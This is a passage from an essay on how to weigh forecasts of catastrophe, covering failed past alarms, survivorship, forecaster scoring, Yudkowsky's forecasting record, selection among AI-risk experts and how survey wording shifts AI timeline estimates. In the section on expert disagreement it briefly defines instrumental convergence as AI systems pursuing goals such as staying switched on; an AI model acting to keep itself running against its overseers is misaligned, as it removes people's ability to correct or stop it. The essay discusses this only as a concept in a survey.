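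The twenty alarms may also not be independent. Down To Earth traces Ehrlich's argument back through two bestsellers of 1948 to the economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that population would inevitably outgrow the food supply. When farming improves, all these forecasts fail together. If the twenty alarms are four arguments that different people repeated, and each argument had a 40% chance of being right, the probability that all four would fail is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Laplace's rule then gives the next alarm a 1/6 chance of being right, instead of 1/22. Counting each repetition as a new failure would then make the discount several times too large.

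Finally, an alarm enters the list of false alarms only when its deadline passes, so the list contains mostly early dates. Suppose that in 1976 someone gave a catastrophe a 40% chance by 2100, with the same risk each year. The chance that nothing would happen by 2026 was 81%, so fifty quiet years have barely tested that forecast. The forecasts that have failed are good evidence about new forecasts of disaster soon, but weaker evidence about forecasts for the end of the century.

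### What the record leaves out

Some predicted disasters did not happen because people acted on the warnings. Before 2000, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, and the new year brought few serious breakdowns. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both warnings could be counted as false alarms because the predicted disasters never came, but the danger to the ozone layer was real, and people still disagree about how much of the software repair was necessary.

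Correct warnings can look like false alarms to an observer who ignores the prevention they prompted. Suppose twenty forecasters each correctly warn of an independent 40% risk if nobody acts, and people then act and cut each risk by three-quarters, to 10%. The probability that none of the dangers happens is 12%, compared with one in 27,000 if nobody had acted.

Anyone whose forecast fails can use this defence, so it needs evidence. The best evidence comes from comparing people who acted on a warning with people who didn't. If firms that ignored the date problem had suffered no more than firms that spent heavily on it, the warning would have been exaggerated. It also matters what the forecaster meant. The 40% estimate is supposed to be the overall probability of catastrophe by 2100, so it should already allow for what people will do about the danger. If she meant 40% unless governments act,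 her overall figure should be lower, and she should make that change in her first estimate.

Near misses also make a record without disasters less reassuring. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war. If it included three crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, and each had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, the probability of getting through all three was about 30%. A forecaster who had put the chance of war at 70% would then have been about right, but her forecast would be remembered as a false alarm. Forecasters can therefore learn things from crises that they can't learn from outcomes alone. But almost any tense week can look like a near miss in hindsight, so this works only if they judge how close each crisis came to war without regard to whether they want the alarm to have been justified.

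Lists of past alarms include only those that somebody remembered. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of catastrophic climate change and found that those which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. The forecasts that reach the public, and that critics later collect, will therefore tend to be the most confident ones, which fail most often. Scientists' hedged forecasts may have done much better without anyone noticing.

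Successful alarms are easy to leave out too. Epidemiologists warned of a severe pandemic for years before covid-19. Omitting that one success from a list with twenty failures cuts the estimate from Laplace's rule nearly in half, from 8.7% (2/23) to 4.5%. Lists of alarms also exclude the disasters that experts played down. Judging whether experts warn too much or too little requires counting those disasters as well as the false alarms.

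#### Nobody records a true prediction of extinction

Rode and Fischbeck remark that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". This is literally true of predictions of human extinction. Suppose people on each of a thousand planets like Earth raise twenty alarms about extinction. If every alarm correctly describes a 10% risk, about 122 planets survive all twenty. If the risk is really 0.1% each time, about 980 survive. Historians on every surviving planet would see that all twenty alarms had failed, however large the risk had been.

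Such a record seems to be evidence that the risks were small, even though the historians could not have seen any other. They know they survived, and survival is about eight times as likely if the risks were small. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two surgeons operates on a patient. One loses half her patients and the other loses 1%. If the patient wakes up, he should think it about 66% likely that he had the better surgeon, even though he could never have observed his own death. The same reasoning seems to apply when everyone's survival is at stake.

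Philosophers still dispute cases of this kind, partly because they disagree about what someone should infer from her own existence. If the patient's reasoning carries over, the calculation with twenty failures holds for extinction as it does for anything else. If it doesn't, the record of extinction alarms can't be used to discount the next one, but the record of other alarms still can. Survivorship can't explain why Ehrlich's famines didn't happen, because plenty of people would have survived them and written about them.

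### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

After an extreme event, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the covid-19 pandemic, journalists look for the people who predicted it. If the public pays attention to forecasts only then, someone who always predicts calamity will look better than a skilled forecaster. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017, and Hoga and Lehmann (2026) describe it in *Time preference effects in forecasting*.

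A small example shows how wrong the ranking can be. Suppose a country has five crises in a hundred years. A skilled forecaster gives a 30% chance of crisis in ten of those years, and a crisis occurs in three of them. She gives about a 2% chance in each of the other ninety years, and a crisis occurs in two of them, so she is calibrated. A second forecaster says 5% every year, and an alarmist says 90%. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

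| Forecaster | Score in the five crisis years | Score over all hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.68 | 0.041 |
| Always says 5% | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Scoring forecasters only in the crisis years makes the alarmist look nearly perfect and the skilled forecaster look foolish, even though the alarmist's score over the whole century is about nineteen times worse. Someone who collects false alarms makes the opposite mistake of scoring forecasters only in the years when nothing happened, when always saying 0% gets the best score. Choosing the forecasts before knowing the outcomes, and then scoring all of them, avoids both mistakes.

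A single correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose a profession has a hundred members, ten of whom predict a crash every year. The other ninety study the evidence, and when a crash is coming, each has a 20% chance of predicting it. On average, 28 people will have predicted a given crash, and ten of them, or 36%, predict one every year. If the crash was harder to foresee and each careful member had only a 5% chance, that share rises to 69%. An investor who then follows someone for having predicted the crash will probably be following someone who predicts one every year. The more surprising the event, the weaker a correct prediction is as evidence of good judgement, unless the forecaster can also show what she predicted in the years without a crash.

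Forecasters may respond to these rewards by shading their numbers. Hoga and Lehmann study events that can happen at any time before a deadline, such as wars and volcanic eruptions. If one happens early, the forecaster gets her score early, but if it doesn't happen she has to wait until the deadline. A forecaster who cares more about early rewards than late ones then does best by overstating the risk. In their simplest case there are two periods, and the Brier score she most wants to achieve leads her to report

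reported probability = (p + q × r) / (1 + q × r)

where p is her true probability that the event will happen, q is the probability that it happens in the first period, and r is how much more she values a score she receives early. If her true estimate is 40%, half of it in the first period, and she values an early score 50% more than a late one, she should report 45%. The bias goes the other way for an event that can be ruled out early but confirmed only at the end.

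Hoga and Lehmann also analysed forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and found strong evidence that forecasters adjust their predictions this way. They conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance that such events will happen soon. This gives some reason to move early dates later, without relying on a list of failed predictions.

For a catastrophe by 2100, the same reasoning absurdly implies that a forecaster should report 100% if she will be dead by then and cares only about scores she lives to see. She will never see a score for a catastrophe that doesn't happen. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, she won't get credit for predicting it either, so the outcome gives her no incentive. The only pressure on her then comes from how people react to the forecast now. That could push her in either direction, since a dramatic number attracts attention but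 can also make her colleagues respect her less.

### One person's record

People also use failed predictions to decide how much to trust a particular person. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky began to say in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, because its builders would be unable to give it safe goals. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from anyone else who was clever and had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel, who put the risk this century in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, based his argument on Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts.

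In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected machines that could build things atom by atom to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to cause human extinction by default. According to Garfinkel, this fear was a large part of why the institute where Yudkowsky went on to work was founded. He says the institute at first hoped to build a superintelligent AI in time to control the new machines. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced Flare, a new programming language for building this AI, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

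Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, a few programmers in a basement find some deep insights and write an AI that needs little computing power and can improve its own code. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he allowed that economic output might grow by a great many orders of magnitude soon after such an AI developed nanotechnology. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and the amount of knowledge a system would need. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the following decade better, since huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to progress in AI. He adds that Hanson didn't foresee this kind of AI either, and had praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

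Only the first two examples are forecasts with known outcomes, and he calls both fairly clear failures. He calls the debate "somewhat disputable" because nobody yet knows how the last stages of AI development will go. His other examples concern arguments that he thinks Yudkowsky overrated, and they persuade only readers who already think those arguments were overrated.

Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these failures and that a balanced survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defends this by saying that Yudkowsky's admirers already hear plenty about his successes. But the selection makes the failures hard to interpret. Someone who makes twenty independent predictions with 70% confidence, and is perfectly calibrated, will get about six wrong, and a critic has a 99% chance of being able to find at least two failures. If the same person were perfectly calibrated at 99% confidence, the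 chance of two or more failures would be only 2%. Two cherry-picked failures are therefore strong evidence against someone who claims near-certainty, but no evidence against someone who claims 70% confidence.

It is unclear how confident Yudkowsky was at the time. He called the nanotechnology date his own guess, and his defenders point out that he also described the AI date as "only a guess" and gave a range of fifteen years. They also object that he was barely an adult and has long disowned what he wrote in those years. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age himself, but thought the nanotechnology forecast too similar to the current one to ignore, because both times Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never discussed what he learned from getting it wrong. This complaint seems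 partly fair, because forecasters who have worked out why they failed are less likely to repeat the mistake. But a defender quoted a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky does acknowledge the 1999 dates, jokingly and rather indirectly.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected for a different reason, which was that Yudkowsky had been among the first to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous and many researchers had since moved a long way towards his position. Ngo considered this much stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list, and argued that most people with cleaner records had never made a claim bold enough to be wrong. He also suspected that critics were unfairly comparing Yudkowsky's first estimates, based on the arguments alone, with estimates that other people had already adjusted towards their colleagues' views.

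Garfinkel answered that being original and being well calibrated are separate virtues. Someone who noticed a danger early deserves credit and may be worth reading carefully, but noticing it early doesn't show whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He seems right about this. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still give the corrected view substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving the 90% and giving the result a weight of 30% produces 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is twice what one would get by ignoring him. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that some practical decisions are much more sensitive to the exact probability. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, but if the risk from AI is below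 50%, it matters in more than half of them.

Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and another participant doubted it, but it shows that people can agree that someone is overconfident and still disagree widely about how much to correct for it. Ngo's method of halving the probability turns 99.99% into 50%, while halving the log-odds, the more usual correction, turns it into 99%. To choose between them, a reader would need to know how often Yudkowsky's near-certain forecasts have come true, including the ones nobody thought worth quoting. Even a complete record would consist mostly of forecasts about technology over a few years, and the reader would still need evidence on whether accuracy on such questions predicts accuracy about catastrophe.

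## Does it matter who chooses to forecast disaster?

The forecaster with the 40% estimate knows that most people in her field took up the subject because it already worried them. If she asks her colleagues whether 40% sounds reasonable, nearly all of them will say yes. Their agreement is less reassuring than it would be from a random sample of people who had studied the evidence, because anyone who found the danger implausible has probably moved on to other work, and she never hears from them.

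### How a filter produces agreement

Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell explaining how a group can end up nearly unanimous even if everyone is honest. Someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. She listens to a first round of arguments and drops the subject if they don't impress her. Otherwise, she raises her remaining objections, hears the replies, and decides again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the case well believe it, because those who weren't persuaded had stopped listening.

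Suppose each round has a true strength, which is positive if a fair judge would find it convincing and negative if not. Each listener's impression is the true strength plus a random error, drawn anew each time from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Listeners stay if their impression is above zero. The table follows 1,000 listeners through three rounds of a weak case and three of a strong one.

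| | Weak case (true strength −0.5) | Strong case (true strength +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Still listening after round 1 | 309 | 691 |
| After round 2 | 95 | 478 |
| After round 3 | 29 | 331 |
| Share of those left who found every round convincing | 100% | 100% |
| Their average impression of each round | 0.64 | 1.01 |

About 3% of hearers remain at the end of the weak case and 33% at the end of the strong one. If a visitor asks the remaining people whether they believe the case, they give the same answer for both. Asking how convincing they found the arguments helps only a little, because their impressions of the arguments' strength differ by 0.37 when the true strengths differ by 1.

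The visitor would learn much more by counting the people who leave. At each round, 69% of the remaining audience leaves if the case is weak, and 31% if it is strong. If seven of ten newcomers leave after the first round, that result is about 25 times as likely with a weak case as with a strong one. He has to count carefully, because even the strong case loses two-thirds of its audience over three rounds. If everyone had to hear all three rounds and judge by their average impression, the strong case would persuade 81% of people and the weak one 19%.

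Trammell also explained why believers find it easy to dismiss each sceptic. If an argument has ten steps and 90% of people accept any given step, about 65% of people will reject at least one. But only 10% reject any particular step, so believers can truthfully say that few people share a given sceptic's objection.

In the comments, a reader called Raemon said that he had come to take the risk from AI seriously over four years, partly because he read critics such as Robin Hanson and found that they missed the main points. But people who leave a debate early will miss the main points even when the case is weak. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence, but thought the filter limited how much anyone could learn from it.

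Critics who left late are more useful. In the weak case, 66 people reject the third round, more than two well-informed critics for every remaining believer, while in the strong case believers outnumber such critics by more than two to one. Another participant, 1a3orn, pointed out that a movement can make these critics scarce by having an off-putting first stage, much as an implausible scam email puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. If only 7% of hearers get past the first round of the weak case, the number who reject the third round falls from 66 to 15. The ratio of critics to believers stays the same, but an outsider will have trouble finding any of these critics. This can happen without anyone in the movement planning it.

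Advocates also choose which arguments people hear. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats each argument as a noisy measurement of a case's strength and works out how listeners should adjust for hearing only some of them. If an advocate presents the best of ten arguments for a case whose true strength is zero, that argument's apparent strength will average about 1.5. A neutral listener who hears an argument with an apparent strength of 1 should therefore think better of the case if the advocate picked the argument at random, but worse of it if that was the best of the ten.

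The filter affects what the forecaster can learn from her colleagues more than what she can learn from the arguments. She already knows her own impressions of the arguments, so she learns nothing more from the fact that she stayed. If she has shrunk her 40% forecast by the right amount for its noise, she doesn't need to lower it further for having stayed, just as someone who has shrunk thirty estimates properly doesn't need to lower the highest one further. Her readers are worse off, because they would never have seen a forecast from her if she had left after the first round.

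### Why people who work on general AI expect it sooner

The best-known attempt to measure selection among AI experts concerns dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had collected public predictions of when AI would reach human level. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared the predictions of people working on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with those of other AI researchers. A colleague had sorted the forecasters into groups, quickly, from his knowledge of the field and some web searches. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000. (AI Impacts is the research group for which Grace wrote.)

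| Group | Predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The two groups' forecasts are 18 years apart, and about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes this to who enters each field. A person's expectations depend partly on what she knows about AI and partly on things like her temperament and view of technological history. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to go into AGI. Their dates will therefore be earlier than those of a random person who learned the same facts.

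This distorts the published predictions because AI researchers made most of them. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were of AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those were of AGI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that published predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades".

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. AI Impacts argues that the bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups, which would make it at most two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. It then treats that upper limit as roughly the size of the bias. The result also depends on which group is treated as unselected. The overall median of 2042 is nine years too early if that group is other AI researchers, and 59 years too early if it is "everyone else", a group of only six people. A separate survey found little difference between computer scientists and other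 academics, although AI Impacts had not looked into it closely.

Selection could easily explain the whole gap between the two groups of researchers, even if neither group knew more than the other. If AGI researchers were the 30% of a field who forecast the earliest dates, and the field's forecasts had a standard deviation of 17 years, their median forecast would be about 18 years earlier than the field's.

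But expertise could explain it too, as AI Impacts acknowledges. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see progress that others will hear about later. They may also be committing the planning fallacy about their own projects. Grace considered whether the shapes of the groups' distributions could distinguish these explanations. The planning fallacy might shorten every waiting time by the same fraction, selection might make the AGI researchers' dates resemble the earliest dates given by other researchers, and expertise might produce a narrower band or rule out certain dates. She found that all of these would look much alike and fit the data about equally well. Outcomes could help tell them apart, but every median in the table is still in the future.

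If selection explains the 18-year gap, readers should move the AGI researchers' dates later, but if expertise explains it, they should move everyone else's dates earlier. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection played no part. That seems right, but it doesn't justify attributing the whole gap to selection.

### Two camps that heard each other out

The filter suggests an obvious experiment, which is to get the people who would have left to stay and hear everything. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. In an earlier tournament, each of the sceptics had given less than a 1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and nine of them were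 superforecasters. The organisers expected the concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%, and found them mainly through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community. (An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.)

Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours over eight weeks, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

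By the end, the median forecast among the concerned had dropped from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had barely risen, from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the groups narrowed by about 8% on the log-odds scale. Even this overstates how far they persuaded each other, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

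Because the organisers recruited people for their views, the gap between the medians doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree. The gap was 250-fold at the start. In the earlier tournament, on the narrower question of extinction from AI, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%, an eightfold gap. A reader also can't get an unbiased forecast by taking the midpoint between 20% and 0.12%, because the midpoint depends on whom the organisers recruited. It would have been higher if they had recruited sceptics who gave 2%.

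The fact that the sceptics didn't change their minds doesn't show that the case is weak either. They had already thought about AI risk in the tournament and come away unpersuaded, so they weren't random newcomers. The experiment does show fairly well that ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain the disagreement between these people. In a survey at the end, each camp could list the other's best arguments much as that camp listed them itself.

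The result also casts doubt on the filter model's assumption that errors are independent from round to round. If they were, someone who had rejected the first round of a strong case would still have a 69% chance of liking the second. After 80 hours, several sceptics should have changed their minds if the case was strong, or several of the concerned if it was weak. The lack of movement in both camps suggests that people react to this kind of argument in much the same way each time they hear it.

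Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar view. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other species after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. If a field attracts people who trust such arguments, a hundred researchers may agree because they share that habit of thought, and adding a hundred more like them would add little evidence.

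Each camp already discounted the other's opinions. The organisers asked participants how much their forecasts would change if various things happened by 2030. For the concerned group, the second most informative event was a change of mind about the risk among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from it. The sceptics would have learned most from superforecasters becoming worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were using their peers' opinions as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. This is sensible if one's peers are good judges, but two groups that both do it can keep disagreeing for as long as neither changes its mind first.

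The two camps were closer on other questions. When the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the median forecast was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Several sceptics called their own forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 worryingly high. Labelling the camps alarmist and complacent would misdescribe many of their members.

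### What happens when people hear the arguments

Some researchers blame the disagreement among AI experts on unfamiliarity with safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

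Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the filter would produce the same correlation even if no one were ignorant of anything important, because people who find the first arguments unconvincing don't go on to learn the terms. Field also tested his explanation more directly in his survey by randomly assigning participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, then asking for their opinions again. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause of scepticism.

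The safety researchers in his survey rated agreement with "overstated" at 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The difference is large, but the safety researchers' average comes from about ten people at most, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They also knew somewhat less than the others about technical topics in machine learning, so each side could attribute the other's view to a lack of knowledge.

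AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that tested arguments on members of the American public, who had not chosen the subject. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument, and estimated it again. The median first answer was 11%. After reading the argument, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. With 500 people, that is about 100 increases and 75 decreases, a difference of slightly less than two standard errors.

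One argument was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It did poorly at raising estimates but ranked third for how compelling people found it, ahead of most of the real arguments. In an earlier and much smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. These answers are weak evidence about whether the case for AI risk is strong, but they suggest that what people say after reading a single short argument depends heavily on what else they are shown with it.

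Estimates moved further in a more favourable audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who is president of MIRI and wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes, and then Kestin, a physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

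| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Most of the selection happened before the talk began. The audience's average estimate on arrival was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, although the Harvard audience was also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People who knew the arguments well arrived with similar estimates to those who knew them slightly, perhaps because the event's title had kept away most newcomers who thought the danger far-fetched.

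Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments. Another possibility is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Two of the ten experts changed their answers, so there is little evidence for either explanation. The anonymous survey reduced the pressure to agree with the speaker but can't have removed it.

People dropped out of the Harvard survey too. Forty answered only the first questionnaire, and the main analysis excludes them. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and it would have been smaller still if some of them had left because the talk put them off. To judge how good its arguments are, a movement should be at least as interested in the people who left as in the 89 who stayed.

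### Selection and incentives on the other side

Selection can also affect general forecasters, such as superforecasters, whom a reader might use as a neutral comparison for worried people. A forecaster who comes to think that AI may well kill everyone has a reason to stop forecasting elections and work on AI safety. Suppose 20 of a hundred general forecasters put the risk at 20% and the other 80 put it at 1%, for an average of 4.8%. If ten of the worried ones leave to work on safety, the average among those who remain falls to 3.1%, while the safety researchers all say 20%. Anyone who treats the remaining forecasters as unselected will lower the safety researchers' estimate too far.

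AI researchers are also self-selected. People who expect AI to end in disaster are less likely to make a career of building it, and Kestin and Soares list this as a possible reason for low estimates of risk in surveys of AI researchers. The same researchers may give early dates for the reasons AI Impacts describes. A survey of them could therefore be biased towards both early dates and low risk, so a reader who corrects only the dates may make the combined forecast less accurate.

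People also point to money and status. Safety researchers' jobs depend on others believing the danger is serious, and admitting that it had shrunk would threaten their funding. But most of them could probably earn more at the companies whose products they worry about, so it is unlikely that many entered the field for money. Those companies and their employees gain if the public thinks AI is safe, and academics may lose their colleagues' respect by talking about extinction. The argument from incentives can be used against either side, and it can be made just as easily about climate change or nuclear war. Anyone who makes it should be able to say how much a particular incentive changes people's forecasts, for example by comparing researchers' forecasts before and after they change employers.

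People who offer no forecast also differ from those who do. Grace noted that people who volunteer public predictions give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. People who consider an AI catastrophe absurd seldom publish a probability for it, and those who consider it likely may keep quiet if their employer sells AI. When few people respond to a survey, both groups could be largely missing. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and 43% of them agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The true share among everyone he emailed could be anywhere from about 4% to 94%, depending on what the others think. Larger surveys can narrow that range by checking whether respondents differ from nonrespondents.

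### When to apply a discount, and how large

A reader who relies on how many experts agree should discount that agreement if the experts entered the field because they already believed the answer they now give. Presumably few people become seismologists because they expect more earthquakes than everyone else does, so agreement among seismologists doesn't need this correction. A reader who has studied the arguments needs it less, because he isn't relying on the number of experts who agree. The same test applies to agreement among sceptics.

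The size of the discount depends on what people believed before they chose their field. Researchers could study this by asking a large group of students for their estimates and following them for several years. The difference in initial estimates between students who later enter the field and those who don't would measure selection. Any change after entry would come from learning or from working with worried colleagues.

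Suppose such a study found that future researchers of the forecaster's catastrophe started at 10% and comparable students at 2%. The difference in log-odds, d, is about 1.7. The adjusted estimate is then

adjusted log-odds = first log-odds − k × d

where k is the share of the initial difference that was error. If k is 1, the students who worried early had no good reason to, and the 40% falls to 11%. If k is 0, they had all noticed something that the others missed, and it stays at 40%. A k of one half gives 22%. The study itself couldn't supply k, but the students' forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years might give some idea of it. The formula also assumes that the evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount wherever they started, which the Harvard audience gives some reason to doubt. And a forecaster who has already shrunk her 40% towards a base rate has replaced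 some of her original starting point, so subtracting all of k × d would count part of the same fault twice.

A second design would measure the strength of the case without requiring researchers to know k. They could choose people at random, pay them to spend as long as the 2023 sceptics did hearing both sides, and ask for their estimates at the end. A hundred people would be more than enough to distinguish a case that persuades 81% of those who hear all of it from one that persuades 19%. The researchers would have to pay enough to keep nearly everyone until the end, including people who get bored or annoyed.

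None of the studies above recorded what experts believed before they chose their careers, and none took a random group through the whole argument. A forecaster can more easily find people who spent a year or two on her subject, understood it and left, then ask them what probability they would give and why they left. If most of them left for better pay and still say 40%, she has little to correct for. But her colleagues' agreement is much weaker evidence than it seemed if most of them left because they had stopped believing the argument.

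## How far does the form of the question move the answer?

The forecaster's last reason for doubting her 40% is that people answer differently when a colleague rewords the question. Researchers can study this without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, by randomly assigning people one of two wordings and comparing their answers. A large difference must come from the wording, but the experiment can't show which wording brought people closer to the truth.

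### Years or probabilities?

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did this with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would be possible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

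The average curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, among people who named years, and after 34 years, in 2057, among people who named probabilities. The survey's headline date of 2047 combines both groups, and using only one form would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later. The 17-year gap between the two forms is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved in the 14 months since the previous survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. It is about as large as the 18-year difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the predictions that MIRI collected.

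The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction, so the effect is closer to a bias than to noise. Anyone who always asks for the probability by a given year will tend to get later dates. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will. Respondents could write "never", but they are hardly prompted to, whereas zero is an ordinary answer when they are asked for the chance within the next ten years.

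Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the respondents may not represent the whole group. To give people with strong views less reason to volunteer, they offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Neither difference seems to matter much, because industry and academic researchers gave the same median risk of extinction, and citation counts had no significant effect on the dates respondents forecast. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not campaigners.

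These checks compare careers, and people with identical careers can disagree. But a skewed sample can't explain the gap between 17 and 34 years, because the researchers divided the same pool of respondents at random.

### Every task or every job?

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 of the respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. This is very odd, because a job consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too.

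*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored it, which is possible.

The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be one of the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

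Other answers in the survey support this. Respondents gave later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers like themselves than for machines outperforming people at every task. They also gave a later date for solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which is a single task. Thinking of a particular hard job or task seems to lead people to give later dates. If so, the date for "every task" may be too early because respondents didn't think of the hard tasks, or the date for "every occupation" may be too late because they thought mainly of hard jobs.

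The researchers repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they analysed answers from 1,580 people, and about 10% of those invited had replied. The date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098, so the gap had narrowed to 56 years. The researchers still didn't know what caused the gap. When AI experts say they expect human-level machines therefore depends heavily on whether the survey asks about tasks or occupations.

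### Four ways to ask about extinction

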